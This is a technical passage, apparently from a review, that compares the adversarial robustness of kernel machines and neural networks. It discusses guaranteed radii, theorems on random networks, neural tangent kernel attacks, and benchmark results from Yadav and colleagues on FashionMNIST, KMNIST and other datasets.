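The guaranteed radius is only a lower limit, and B itself depends on σ. For the four-pixel machine we can compare the guarantee with the true distance. Here training fits the labels exactly, so g = 1:

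| Length scale σ | Function norm B | Guaranteed radius | True adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

At σ = 10 the guarantee is nearly exact, but at σ = 0.5 it is about a third of the true distance. When σ drops from 1 to 0.5, the guarantee falls while the true distance rises slightly, so comparing guarantees can put even two kernel machines in the wrong order.

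In this example B falls as σ shrinks, but with other data it can rise. Suppose a machine exactly fits two training examples, each labelled +1 or −1, whose similarity is k. If their labels differ, B² = 2/(1 − k). If their labels agree, B² = 2/(1 + k). Shrinking σ lowers k, which makes B smaller in the first case and larger in the second. Neighbours with the same label can share one broad bump when σ is long, but the machine must fit a separate bump to each when σ is short. Once σ is so short that no two examples are similar, B² equals the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, B is then 100, and the guaranteed radius at a training example is only about σ/100. For large training sets in which most neighbours belong to the same class, shortening σ is therefore likely to weaken the guarantee both directly and by increasing B.

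The bound is loose because it lets the feature vector move in any direction. Real inputs map to only a thin, curved part of feature space, and the worst direction usually leads out of it. Yadav and colleagues say that defences based on bounds in feature space are often too conservative. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) uses the phrase "quick but primitive" for a similar method, which limits the slope of the score using the function norm.

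A guarantee can be stronger if it depends on the slope near the input instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. A global bound depends on those transitions even for inputs far away from them. Let S(R) be the greatest slope of the difference between the top score and a rival's within distance R of the input. They proved that this rival cannot overtake the top class within

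min(R, g/S(R)),

for any choice of R. If g is 0.6 and the slope is at most 2 within a distance of 0.5, the answer cannot change within 0.3. In their experiments, local estimates of the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

The method is exact for linear classifiers. For Gaussian kernel machines, Hein and Andriushchenko call their bound "not very tight", because it assumes the worst case separately for every pair of training examples. They also derived the bound for neural networks with one hidden layer, so kernel machines are not the only classifiers with a guaranteed radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for networks in general, based on the lead of the top score and a limit on the slope. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the function norm to networks, but notes that it is difficult to approximate.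 For a kernel machine, B can be calculated exactly from the weights and the kernel, which makes the guarantee easier to calculate but not necessarily larger.

If the guaranteed radius for a kernel machine on a given input were longer than a change that fools a network on that input, the kernel machine would be provably more robust there. Yadav and colleagues attacked both kinds of model but offer no such proof. In all of these formulas, the model family determines how the radius depends on g, B and σ, and training determines g and B.

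### Random neural networks

Theorems about networks with random weights seem at first to support the case for kernel machines. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j · x).

Each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each w_j are independent normal random variables with variance 1/d. The input is any fixed vector with Euclidean norm √d.

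With high probability, both the score and the length of its gradient are then of order 1. If φ is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. The score is therefore nearly linear over distances much shorter than √d, and a single gradient step with a length of order 1 changes its sign. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this is 1.8%, times a constant that depends on φ and on the required probability of success. They note that with φ(z) = max(0, z), the same direction or its opposite works for every input.

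Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. They needed the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. The theorems make these assumptions:

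| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Function φ | Change relative to input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth φ | One | Less than exponential in d | Bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate | About 1/√d |
| Bubeck and colleagues, max(0, z) | One | Above about d(log d)², below about exp(d^0.24) | max(0, z) | About 1/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | max(0, z) | About 1/√d, times a constant that grows exponentially with depth |
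| Montanari and Wu | One or more | Any width that grows with d | Almost any, with slope bounded by a polynomial | Just above 1/√d |

Some limit on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes a nearly constant function. An attack can barely change the output of such a network, but the network would also be useless as a classifier. They did not determine how vulnerability changes at intermediate depths.

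All of these theorems describe networks before training. A random network has no correct outputs to compare against, so an adversarial example here is a small change to the input that reverses the sign of the output. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite a proof by Vardi and colleagues that certain trained networks with one hidden layer are also easy to fool, if they classify all their training data correctly and the number of training examples is at most about √d. For 32 by 32 colour images, √d is about 55, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of that size.

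The theorems do not favour kernel machines either. Montanari and Wu's result also holds for Gaussian processes, random functions whose values at different inputs are correlated according to a kernel. Very wide random networks behave like these processes. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same connection in the other direction to derive a guaranteed radius for random networks under the L1 norm.

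For the Gaussian kernel, if the random function's typical value is 1, each entry of its gradient is typically 1/σ in size. The gradient then has length √d/σ, so the nearest point where the function changes sign is about σ/√d away. When σ is similar to the length of the input, this distance is about 1/√d of that length, as it is for random networks. Training chooses a kernel machine's weights to keep the examples away from the boundary, so a trained machine is not a random function, but training does the same for a neural network.

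## Does a very wide neural network share the weaknesses of the kernel machine it approximates?

A neural network and a Gaussian kernel machine differ in several ways, including the functions they can compute, how they are trained and whether they learn features. The neural tangent kernel allows a narrower comparison, because a network that is wide enough and trained in small enough steps behaves like a kernel machine whose kernel is fixed before training. Researchers can then vary how far the network departs from that kernel while keeping its design nearly the same.

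### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(x; w) for the score of a network with weights w. A small change Δw in the weights changes the score by about ∇_w f(x) · Δw, where the gradient is taken over the weights instead of the input. With a squared loss and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent is

Δw = η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) ∇_w f(x_i).

The score at any input x therefore changes by about

η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) Θ(x, x_i), where Θ(x, z) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(z).

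The neural tangent kernel, Θ, measures the similarity between two inputs. It is high when the same weights affect the scores of both inputs in the same way. Each training step changes the network's score for an input by a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. If Θ never changes, these changes add up to another such sum, and the trained network is a kernel machine plus the function that the network computed with its random starting weights.

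A network with one hidden layer shows why Θ hardly changes when the layer is wide. Bubeck and colleagues' random network, rescaled so that inputs have length 1, is f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_s a_s max(0, w_s · x). If only the vectors w_s are trained, Θ(x, z) is x · z times the share of hidden units that are active (w_s · x above zero) for both inputs. With many random units, that share is ½ minus the angle between x and z divided by 360°. Training can change the score by about 1 by moving each w_s only about 1/√k, because the effects of the k movements add up. Θ changes only when units switch on or off. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that movements of this size switch at most on the order of √k units for a given input, which is about 1% of 10,000 units, ignoring constants.

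This kind of training is called lazy because the outputs of the hidden layers barely change. In feature learning, also called rich training, the hidden units come to respond to patterns useful for the task. Which kind occurs depends on more than width. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the output weights as other factors, and argues that "rich" covers many different outcomes. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) uses a single parameter to make the same network lazier or richer.

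### An attack that never touches the network

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used the neural tangent kernel to compute adversarial examples for a network without access to its weights. They took the fast gradient sign step using the gradient of the kernel machine's score instead of the network's. An attacker can calculate this gradient from the network's design and the training data, even before anyone trains the network.

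They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units. The networks either classified MNIST digits, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on changes to the image, or told cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. They trained three networks for each dataset from different random weights. Throughout training, the kernel's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the network's. Images altered using the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as images altered using the network itself, and both attacks eventually reduced accuracy to 0%.

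These networks were trained with small learning rates and stayed close to the lazy regime, so the result does not extend to networks that learn features. Tsilivis and Kempe also subtracted each network's starting output before they compared gradients, because the kernel formula leaves it out.

### Robust and fragile parts of a fixed kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe also used the kernel to split a trained score into separate features. The matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples has eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i. The fully trained kernel machine's score is a sum with one term for each eigenvector, and each term can serve as a classifier by itself. Tsilivis and Kempe measured each term's accuracy on unaltered images and under a single-step attack on that term.

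The terms with the largest eigenvalues tended to keep some accuracy under attack. Many other terms classified unaltered images better than chance but had almost no accuracy under attack. A network with a fixed kernel can therefore rely on fragile features without learning any features.

Gradient descent also fits the terms with large eigenvalues first. After time t, it has fitted a share 1 − exp(−ηλ_i t) of the i-th term. If two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, then at ηt = 5 it has fitted 99% of the first term and 5% of the second. This helps explain why robustness can fall late in training while clean accuracy is still rising.

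Tsilivis and Kempe found that discarding the fragile terms was not enough to make a good robust classifier. Keeping only the most robust terms gave some robustness on cars and airplanes, but on the ten digits they could not get useful accuracy this way without giving up robustness.

They then tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network as it trained on CIFAR-10 outside the lazy regime. Adversarial training changed the kernel more than ordinary training did, but the kernel stabilized after a few passes through the data. Adversarial training also shifted more of the kernel's weight to its 20 largest eigenvalues. They take this as a sign that the network came to depend more on robust features, though they had established the link between large eigenvalues and robustness only for fixed kernels.

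### Why transfer does not show equal distance

An adversarial example "transfers" if it was made for one model and also fools another. Transfer shows that the two models are weak in the same direction, but their decision boundaries may lie at very different distances from the original input.

Two classifiers with scores 3a + 4b − 5 and 3a + 4b − 3 have identical gradients, so every gradient attack produces the same change for both. At the input (1, 1), the first boundary is 0.4 away and the second is 0.8 away. A change of length 1 along the shared attack direction changes both classifications, although the second classifier has twice the adversarial distance of the first.

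Even modest agreement between two models' gradients is very useful to an attacker. If the boundary is flat and the shortest path to it has length r*, an attack whose direction has a cosine of c with that path crosses the boundary at a distance of r*/c. A cosine of 0.5 therefore only doubles the length of the change, whereas a random direction in d dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√d, which makes the change about √d times as long.

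Tsilivis and Kempe compared two attacks on the same network, at one budget for each dataset. Their result shows that an attacker can use the kernel to find a good direction for attacking the network, but not whether the network or the kernel machine has a decision boundary closer to the inputs. Attacking each model directly over a range of budgets is a better way to find out.

### Giving a kernel machine the network's own kernel

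In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared neural networks with kernel machines that approximate them. They trained networks to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, computed each network's tangent kernel after training, and trained a support vector machine with that kernel. The networks had three layers of 100 sigmoid units. Sigmoids are smooth, which matters because an attack on the support vector machine needs second derivatives of the network, and the second derivative of max(0, z) is zero or undefined.

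The attack was projected gradient descent with seven steps under an L-infinity budget. Engel and colleagues used it in three ways, over ten trials:

- They attacked each network and each support vector machine directly.
- They swapped the altered images between a network and its own support vector machine.
- They tested each model on images made for the nine other networks or their support vector machines.

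The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks they came from, and their error rose differently as the attack budget increased. Kernel models imitate networks much better on unaltered inputs. Engel and colleagues built kernel models of a related kind for eight combinations of network and dataset, and each model's test accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the network's. Close agreement on ordinary inputs therefore does not reliably predict how similarly the two will behave under attack.

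They concluded that the infinite-width limit is a poor approximation of a network under attack, partly because Tsilivis and Kempe had found that the kernel's gradients matched the network's less closely as training went on. Their own experiment did not test that limit, because its kernels came from trained networks only 100 units wide and so included whatever features those networks had learned. This makes it more interesting that the kernel machines were still easier to fool than the networks. However, the attack was short, at seven steps, and may have overstated the robustness of either model.

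### Lazy networks remain easy to fool

Wang and colleagues proved that random networks remain vulnerable to a single gradient step after lazy training. If each w_s moves by at most C/√k, the score of the one-hidden-layer network above changes by at most C, and most of its gradient remains. A step of length about 1/√d therefore still changes the answer. With high probability, this holds simultaneously for every network whose weights stay that close to their starting values, so adversarial training cannot help unless it moves the weights further.

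The theorem requires the width k to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, so for images of ordinary size the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

In those experiments, the networks distinguished 0s from 1s in MNIST images of 25 to 784 pixels, with a test error below 1%. The smallest change along the gradient that altered a network's classification shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. This change was larger when Wang and colleagues let the weights move further during training.

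They also trained networks adversarially while capping how far each w_s could move. They attacked full-size digits, scaled to length 1, with changes of length 0.2. Robust accuracy was close to zero when the cap was well below 25/√k, and the networks withstood the attack completely when it was slightly higher. At 1,000 units, 25/√k is 0.79, about 3% of the typical starting length of w_s, so a little extra movement made a large difference on this easy task. But a cap of 25/√k still shrinks with width at the rate that defines lazy training, so the jump in robust accuracy is not evidence that the networks had learned new features.

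### Accuracy and sensitivity in different training regimes

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) compares training regimes mathematically. The networks have one hidden layer and predict a number instead of a class. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a quadratic function and the training data are unlimited. Sensitivity is the average squared length of the network's gradient with respect to its input, divided by the same quantity for the target.

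They studied networks that train only their output weights, networks linearized around their starting weights (the neural tangent regime), and networks that train their hidden weights fully and learn features. In each regime they found conditions under which

test error + sensitivity = 1,

where the test error is a share of the target's variance. The more accurately a model fits the target, the more sensitive it is.

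With Gaussian inputs, the average squared gradient of a quadratic function is always twice its variance. A least-squares fit splits the target's variance into a part the model captures and a part that remains as error. A quadratic model that captures half of the variance therefore has half of the target's sensitivity, measured by average squared gradient.

Suppose there are 450 input dimensions and 225 hidden units. If the target depends equally on all 450 directions, the fully trained network and the neural tangent model both have an error of 50% and half the target's sensitivity. If the target depends equally on only 45 directions, the fully trained network learns it exactly and is as sensitive as the target, while the neural tangent model has an error of about 27% and is less sensitive. Feature learning makes the network more sensitive here only because the network fits the target better.

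Dohmatob and Bietti also report that a lazy network inherits the sensitivity of its random starting function, although the starting function does not affect its test error. This is hard to reconcile with their formulas. The starting function is Σ_s z_s (w_s · x)², and training adds 2 Σ_s (w_s · x)(a_s · x), where the vectors a_s can take any value. Setting a_s = −z_s w_s/2 cancels the starting function. With unlimited data, the best fit should therefore be the same function, with the same sensitivity, whether or not the starting function is included. The effect is more plausible with limited data, because training corrects the starting function at the training examples but may leave part of it elsewhere.

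Sensitivity is also different from adversarial distance. Doubling a classifier's score makes its squared gradient four times larger but leaves the decision boundary where it was.

### Kernel form or learned features?

Vulnerability does not depend on feature learning, because lazy networks and fixed tangent kernels are both easy to fool. Being a kernel machine is not enough to make a model robust either. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) develops an exact kernel form for finite trained classifiers, using a kernel that depends on the path the weights took during training, so an easily fooled network can be rewritten as a kernel machine.

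The choice of kernel matters more. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) reports qualitatively different sensitivity for the hidden-unit functions tanh(z) and z², and the hidden-unit function determines the tangent kernel. A tangent kernel also lacks the adjustable length scale of a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, so its weaknesses are poor evidence about kernel machines with a short length scale.

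A model's robustness also depends on which features it learns. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) discusses dense Hopfield networks, which compare an input with stored patterns. These networks are vulnerable to attack when the patterns are separate features, but resist it when the patterns resemble whole examples. An attack then tends to retrieve a meaningful stored example. The theory also suggests why larger feature-based networks are often more robust than smaller ones.

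None of these studies measured adversarial distance in one architecture under ordinary training while varying the degree of laziness and holding clean accuracy equal. That experiment would isolate the effect of feature learning. Recursive Feature Machines allow a similar test because they add feature learning to a kernel machine.

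## Which withstands the same attacks better, a neural network or a kernel machine?

In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues attacked five support vector machines on each of their two tasks, telling 4s from 5s and airplanes from automobiles. One machine was linear, two had polynomial kernels and two had Gaussian kernels of different widths. These were their error rates on new images and their average adversarial distances in L2:

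| Support vector machine | Digits, error | Digits, distance | Photographs, error | Photographs, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, an image and its nearest neighbour in the other class are 0.72 apart on average. If a classifier is right about both, the boundary runs between them, and their two adversarial distances cannot add up to more than the gap. An accurate classifier's average adversarial distance can therefore be at most roughly half the gap, or 0.36. The narrower Gaussian machine comes close, at 0.32, and also made the fewest errors. On the photographs, half the gap is about 0.20, and no machine exceeded 0.06.

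Fawzi and colleagues measured these distances on the training images. This may make the narrow Gaussian machine look more robust than it is, because its score is a sum of bumps centred on those images, and the distances around new digits could be shorter. The narrow kernel can also treat the two classes very differently. Fawzi and colleagues observed that Gaussian machines often assign small pockets of the input space to one class and the rest to the other, so random noise of any length may fail to change the answer for an image of the second class. They did not attack a neural network on these two tasks, so their results only compare kernel machines with each other.

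Wang's (2021) MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, compared kernel classifiers with neural networks and found them "non-robust in similar ways". Its theoretical analysis of simple models and simple data also gives evidence that clean accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to conflict. Wang concluded that getting a robust classifier requires deliberately choosing a suitable model family or training directly for robust accuracy.

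### A larger comparison in 2026

In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about kernel machines. They used three collections of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They also ran smaller tests on colour images and tables of data.

The kernel machines used Gaussian or Laplacian kernels and one of three losses. Kernel ridge regression penalizes the squared difference between the scores and fixed targets, kernel logistic regression uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, and the support vector machine uses its own loss. The neural networks were fully connected networks with two to five layers, LeNet, and WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network.

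For most models, the researchers searched over settings such as the length scale or the number of layers and kept the version with the highest clean accuracy on validation images. This rule prevents them from picking a kernel machine because it happened to resist attack, but it doesn't make clean accuracy equal across model families. They then attacked the models with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with a version that adapts its step size, and reported the lower robust accuracy.

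On FashionMNIST the kernel machines did much better under L-infinity attacks:

| Model, FashionMNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% |
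| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% |

The best evidence for kernel machines here is the comparison of LeNet with Laplacian ridge regression. Their clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which cannot explain the 39-point difference in their robust accuracies at 8/255. But the gap between the Gaussian support vector machine and Laplacian logistic regression, both kernel machines, is 22 points, nearly as large as the 24 points between LeNet and the Gaussian support vector machine. The networks differ from each other just as much, so whether a model is a kernel machine is only a weak guide to how robust it is.

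KMNIST gives a less one-sided picture:

| Model, KMNIST | Clean accuracy | At 8/255 | At 20/255 | At 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| LeNet | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
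| Laplacian logistic regression | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |

At 8/255 both networks beat all four kernel machines in the table, but at 20/255 the three Laplacian machines lead. WideResNet has the highest robust accuracy of the six models up to 12/255, then drops sharply. On QMNIST, it also goes from leading Laplacian ridge regression at 12/255 (96.7% to 95.1%) to trailing it at 20/255 (75.9% to 89.6%). Yadav and colleagues say that kernel machines lose accuracy more gracefully as the budget grows, which is a fair summary. Which model is more robust on these two datasets therefore depends on the budget.

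The comparison of WideResNet with LeNet was meant to show that LeNet's small size was not the reason it lost to kernel machines. The FashionMNIST results support this, since WideResNet is more fragile than LeNet at every attack budget from 1/255 upwards. The KMNIST and QMNIST results support it only at large budgets.

### One kernel machine far ahead of the rest

On KMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4% at a budget of 40/255, about a sixth of the brightness range. Adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%, and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues give two figures for the Gaussian support vector machine, 16.2% and the 3.9% in the table above. With either figure, accuracy differed more between the best and worst Gaussian machines than between the best Gaussian machine and the adversarially trained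 networks.

Most of the other kernel machines do not do well at this budget in absolute terms. Fawzi and colleagues note that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier scores 10% at any budget, and ridge regression with either kernel scores only slightly higher.

The comparison also puts the two adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage. Yadav and colleagues trained them on KMNIST against changes of up to 16/255, and an attack at 40/255 is two and a half times that size. Gaussian logistic regression's result is still impressive because it had no adversarial training, but a comparison with networks trained against changes of up to 40/255 would have been fairer.

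Replacing a network with the most robust kernel machine lowers clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression classified 87.0% of unaltered images correctly, less than any model in the first table, and only its adversarially trained variant had lower clean accuracy. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 72.3%, about the same as that of the Laplacian version. Logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than nearly all the other models on KMNIST and QMNIST. Adversarial training lowers a network's clean accuracy too, so this loss does not rule out the kernel machine as an alternative to an adversarially trained network.

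Under L2 attacks, the kernel machine's lead over adversarially trained networks was smaller. Laplacian ridge regression with ordinary training did about as well as a fully connected network and a LeNet trained against L2 changes of length 1.

### Pairs of classes and single images

An average over ten classes can hide large differences, so Yadav and colleagues also trained separate models for each of the 45 pairs of classes in each greyscale dataset. Kernel machines were more robust on most pairs, and their advantage grew with the attack budget. In telling T-shirts from bags, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than a fully connected network at a budget of 20/255, so the network classified fewer than 30% of the attacked images correctly, which is worse than guessing. The clean accuracy of logistic regression on such pairs was mostly competitive with that of the networks,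 so its lower clean accuracy is mainly a problem when it has to separate all ten classes.

They then used bisection to estimate the adversarial distance of single images, which is the smallest L-infinity change that fools a model. They did this for 388 random FashionMNIST test images that every model classified correctly, and divided the distance for Gaussian logistic regression by the distance for each other model. A ratio of 2 means that the kernel machine withstood twice as large a change to that image. The median ratio was above 1 even against the two adversarially trained networks, whose training budget was 8/255. The median was close to 2 on 423 KMNIST images and above 1 on 479 QMNIST images.

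This test has one advantage over comparing robust accuracies, which is that it needs no choice of budget. If a network fails at 40/255 only because it trained for 16/255, the distance it achieved still counts. But keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly favours the less accurate models. An image that logistic regression misclassifies without any attack lowers its robust accuracy but is excluded here. Each distance is also only an upper bound, so a ratio will be too high if the attack works less well on the kernel machine than on the network. Yadav and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical guarantee among their limitations.

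### Colour images and tables of data

Kernel machines have a smaller advantage on harder images. Yadav and colleagues randomly picked five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and frogs, and kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by at most 4 points. Their account of LeNet is inconsistent. They write that kernel machines were more robust than both fully connected networks and LeNet on CIFAR-10, but later that LeNet did about as well as kernel machines under L2 attacks and better under L-infinity attacks. Laplacian ridge regression and the fully connected network were about equally robust on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

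This fits older measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, in which a Gaussian kernel machine with σ² = 0.1 had four times the adversarial distance of a linear machine on digits, but only one and a half times on photographs. A short length scale helps when images of the same class are close together and different classes are far apart. Photographs of airplanes vary so much that the nearest neighbour of one may well be a photograph of an automobile.

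For tables of data they used an attack that has to keep each altered record plausible, for example by respecting relations between columns that hold throughout the dataset. They compared a fully connected network with Laplacian or Gaussian ridge regression and with a Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel machine that also learns features. These are the accuracies after the attack at the middle one of three budgets:

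| Dataset | Network | Ridge regression | Recursive Feature Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (websites) | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank Marketing | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the first two datasets and less robust on Adult. At this budget, though, only one kernel machine beats the network on each of the first two datasets, and it is a different one each time. The accuracies also cover only records that still met the constraints after the attack, so each model may have been scored on a different set of records. Some accuracies rise as the budget grows, which could not happen if the records stayed the same and the attack were perfect. The models are therefore hard to rank from these figures.

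### Length scale, smoothness and regularization

Yadav and colleagues varied one setting of ridge regression at a time to find out what makes one kernel machine more robust than another. With the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally raised accuracy under strong attacks but could lower clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect was less regular and depended on the dataset.

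They varied smoothness with the Matérn kernels, a family that has a smoothness parameter ν. The Laplacian kernel is the roughest one they used, at ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν goes to infinity. One of those in between, at ν = 3/2, is

K(x, z) = (1 + √3 r/σ) · exp(−√3 r/σ), where r = ‖x − z‖.

Robust accuracy fell as the smoothness parameter ν rose on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, and showed no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. σ was the same for every ν, but the kernel still gets wider as ν rises. At a distance of one length scale, the similarity is 0.37 for the Laplacian kernel, 0.48 at ν = 3/2 and 0.61 for the Gaussian. Part of the effect may therefore come from width rather than smoothness.

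The rule also doesn't carry over to other losses. In logistic regression on KMNIST, the model with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy at a perturbation size of 40/255, while the model with the much rougher Laplacian kernel kept 12.5%.

The penalty on the function norm mattered less. On the three greyscale datasets, only large penalties improved robustness, and they lowered accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, they had no consistent benefit.

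### Adding learned features to a kernel machine

A Recursive Feature Machine changes the way in which a kernel machine measures distance. It replaces K(x, z) with K(√M x, √M z), where M is a d by d matrix that it learns as follows:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, which leaves distances as they are, and train an ordinary kernel machine.
2. Compute the gradient of each class score at every training example, multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, add up the matrices for the classes, and average over the examples. The result is the new M.
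3. Train the kernel machine again with the new M, and repeat.

The new M stretches the directions in which the scores change quickly and shrinks the others. If M has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a change of 0.1 to the first coordinate counts as 0.2, and the same change to the second counts as 0.05. This makes the machine less sensitive to directions that have nothing to do with the class, which helps accuracy. But an attacker moves the input in the directions the scores depend on, where every change now counts for more.

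The measurements fit this reasoning. Yadav and colleagues allowed up to five rounds, and the robust accuracy of Laplacian machines fell as the rounds went on. On KMNIST and QMNIST plain ridge regression was more robust than the Recursive Feature Machine under every budget and attack, while on FashionMNIST they were about equal. SVHN shows the exchange most clearly. These are the robust accuracies of a Gaussian machine with a length scale of 0.05, before and after it learned features:

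| L-infinity budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Feature learning gave the Recursive Feature Machine 20 points more clean accuracy than the machine it started from, but by a perturbation size of 4/255 it was the weaker of the two. Yadav and colleagues rank it as the best model on SVHN. Their ranking doesn't include the starting machine, because they selected models by clean accuracy and so chose ridge regression with other settings.

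Even so, Recursive Feature Machines were almost always more robust than fully connected networks on pairs of classes, and about as accurate as LeNet. Feature learning therefore accounts for some loss of robustness, but a model can learn features and still be harder to fool than a network. Clean accuracy changed along with the features, so these tests do not isolate the effect of the features.

### Random features

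Yadav and colleagues also tested random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with less computation. Such a classifier multiplies the input by a matrix W of random numbers, applies a fixed function to each result, and takes a weighted sum. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum. The fixed function and the distribution of the random numbers determine which kernel the classifier approximates.

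The result is a neural network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights never change. With the Gaussian kernel, robustness rose steadily with the number of features. With 50,000 features and the cross-entropy loss, the classifier reached 42.9% on FashionMNIST at 8/255, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and 50.7% for the Gaussian support vector machine. Its clean accuracy was 89.7%. So a wide enough network can come close to the robustness of a kernel machine if its hidden weights have the right distribution.

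An earlier theoretical analysis by Hassani and Javanmard indicated that extra features make such classifiers less robust. Yadav and colleagues suspect that its assumption about how evenly the features spread is too pessimistic. With the Laplacian kernel, extra features also improved robustness under the cross-entropy loss, but their effect was erratic under the squared loss. With either loss, much of the Laplacian version's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

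### Adversarial training of kernel machines

An L-infinity attack with a small budget ε can change the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, so Yadav and colleagues add this amount to the training loss. For two classes and the logistic loss ℓ, they minimize

Σ_i [ ℓ_i(f(x_i)) + ε ‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ ] + (λ/2) B²,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, B is the function norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty on it. The problem is convex. Its solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples plus a weighted sum of the derivatives of those similarities, so it can set the slope at each example as well as the height. With ten classes the number of weights becomes very large. Yadav and colleagues reduce it by restricting the form of the derivative terms, and the problem is then no longer convex.

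The method improved robustness further. On KMNIST, a Gaussian logistic regression trained in this way had an accuracy of 88.4% on clean images and 82.4% under attack at 20/255. In the tests on single images, the adversarially trained machines were the most robust. For the ten-class case, Yadav and colleagues departed from their general rule and chose the length scale partly for its robustness. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet and 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. The method also requires a kernel that is smooth everywhere, which excludes the Laplacian.

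### Why do the two studies disagree?

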